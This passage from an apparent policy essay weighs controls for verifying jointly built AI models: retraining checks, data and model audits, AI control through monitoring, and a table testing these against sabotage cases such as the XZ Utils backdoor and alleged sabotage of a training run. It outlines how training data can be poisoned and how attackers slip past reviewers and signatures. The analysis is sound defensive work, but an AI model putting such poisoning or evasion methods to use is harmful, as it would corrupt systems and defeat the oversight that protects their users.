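Even a perfect repetition checks only the training process. If the agreed data contains 250 poisoned documents, a model honestly retrained on it will learn from them too. So repetition has to be combined with searches of the data and tests of the finished model, neither of which is reliable by itself. Because nobody may ever be certain that a model is clean, Banerjee and Aarne would add AI control, which means monitoring the model in use and blocking harmful actions.

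Governments have begun to recommend these measures. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, including Britain's and Australia's, advised organisations to track where AI training data comes from, verify that it has not changed, and sign approved revisions. In 2023, agencies from 18 countries backed guidelines for secure AI development led by British and American agencies, but China was not among those countries. American and Chinese partners would therefore have to negotiate their own controls.

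Practice lags behind the advice. The Python Package Index, which distributes LiteLLM and much other AI software, reported in its review of 2025 that fewer than one in five uploads that year came with a signed record of their origin. Banerjee and Aarne consider infrastructure security, data auditing, model auditing and AI control significantly underdeveloped, and doubt that market incentives alone will change this. They want the US government to publish voluntary security frameworks for AI and to organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison advanced models.

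### Testing the controls against known cases

The next table applies these measures to the documented cases. Its entries are judgements about what a measure would have achieved if someone had applied it properly, except where they describe what people did at the time.

| Case | Would probably have prevented it | Could have exposed it | Would have missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | Verified identity for anyone with release rights | Comparing the release package with the public code; a second reviewer | Signatures; component lists; a week's wait |
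| Dual EC | Choosing the fixed values together by a public method | Outside experts, who did warn of the weakness | Identity checks; signatures; independent rebuilding |
| Minnesota patches | Code review, which stopped the flawed changes; verified identity | Records linking the false names to one source | Signatures under false names |
| ByteDance, if the allegation is true | Limited access to training; a second person's approval | Logs that the intern could not alter; repeating part of a run | Checks on foreign affiliations |
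| LiteLLM | Keeping publishing rights away from the scanner; a few days' wait | Comparing the package with the reviewed code; provenance records | Checks on the maintainers; review of the public code |
| Moscow embassy | Inspectors wherever workers made the parts | Examining the structure, which did reveal the devices | Identity checks on the contractors; control of the finished site |

No measure in the table would have prevented all six cases. Identity checks would have helped against false names, but the NSA's experts, the ByteDance intern and the Soviet contractors were known to the people they worked with. Signatures are the weakest form of prevention, because in most of these cases the attacker had or could have had a valid signature. They are still worth using because they leave a record.

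The XZ case shows a limit of rebuilding. An institute that rebuilt the program from Tan's release package would have reproduced the backdoor. To detect it, the institute would have had to start from the public repository and notice that the package contained a script the repository did not. Legitimate release packages often contain extra generated files too, so this difference alone would not have proved an attack. A project can avoid this ambiguity by releasing only files that are in the reviewed code.

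Dual EC would have survived most software controls, because its fixed values were public, identical in every copy and part of an approved standard.

The comparison also favours the controls unfairly, because it tests them against attacks whose methods are now public. Tan would have planned differently if faced with two reviewers and an independent rebuild, and might have added a subtle flaw that looked like an ordinary mistake. The controls would still have slowed the attack and raised the risk of exposure, which may be enough to deter a partner with something to lose.

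### Open code without open control

Bucknall and colleagues favour open development and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws) for verification software. The XZ case shows why open development needs careful organisation, since open participation let Tan plant the backdoor, although access to the code later helped Andres Freund trace it.

Reading the code and changing it are separate permissions. The two institutes could publish their testing program while allowing only identified staff to alter it. A stranger could still suggest a correction, but a member of staff would have to understand it, rewrite or adopt it under their own name, and take responsibility for it. The institutes would lose some volunteers as a result. Paying a second maintainer at each institute would make up for part of the loss and make it harder for a stranger to exploit one person's exhaustion.

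Bounty hunters usually look for flaws they can demonstrate, but Freund initially had only a half-second delay and some odd error messages. The institutes should therefore also pay bounties for well-documented suspicions, at a lower rate. They should automatically send every report to both sides, because a saboteur could be among the people who receive reports, as Tan was for XZ. They should refuse payment to anyone connected with the author of the faulty code; otherwise an engineer could plant a flaw and have a friend collect the reward.

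Some parts of a joint project cannot be made public. Publishing the test questions would let developers train on them, and publishing unreleased weights would make the model available to anyone. Only the institutes' own reviewers can inspect those parts.
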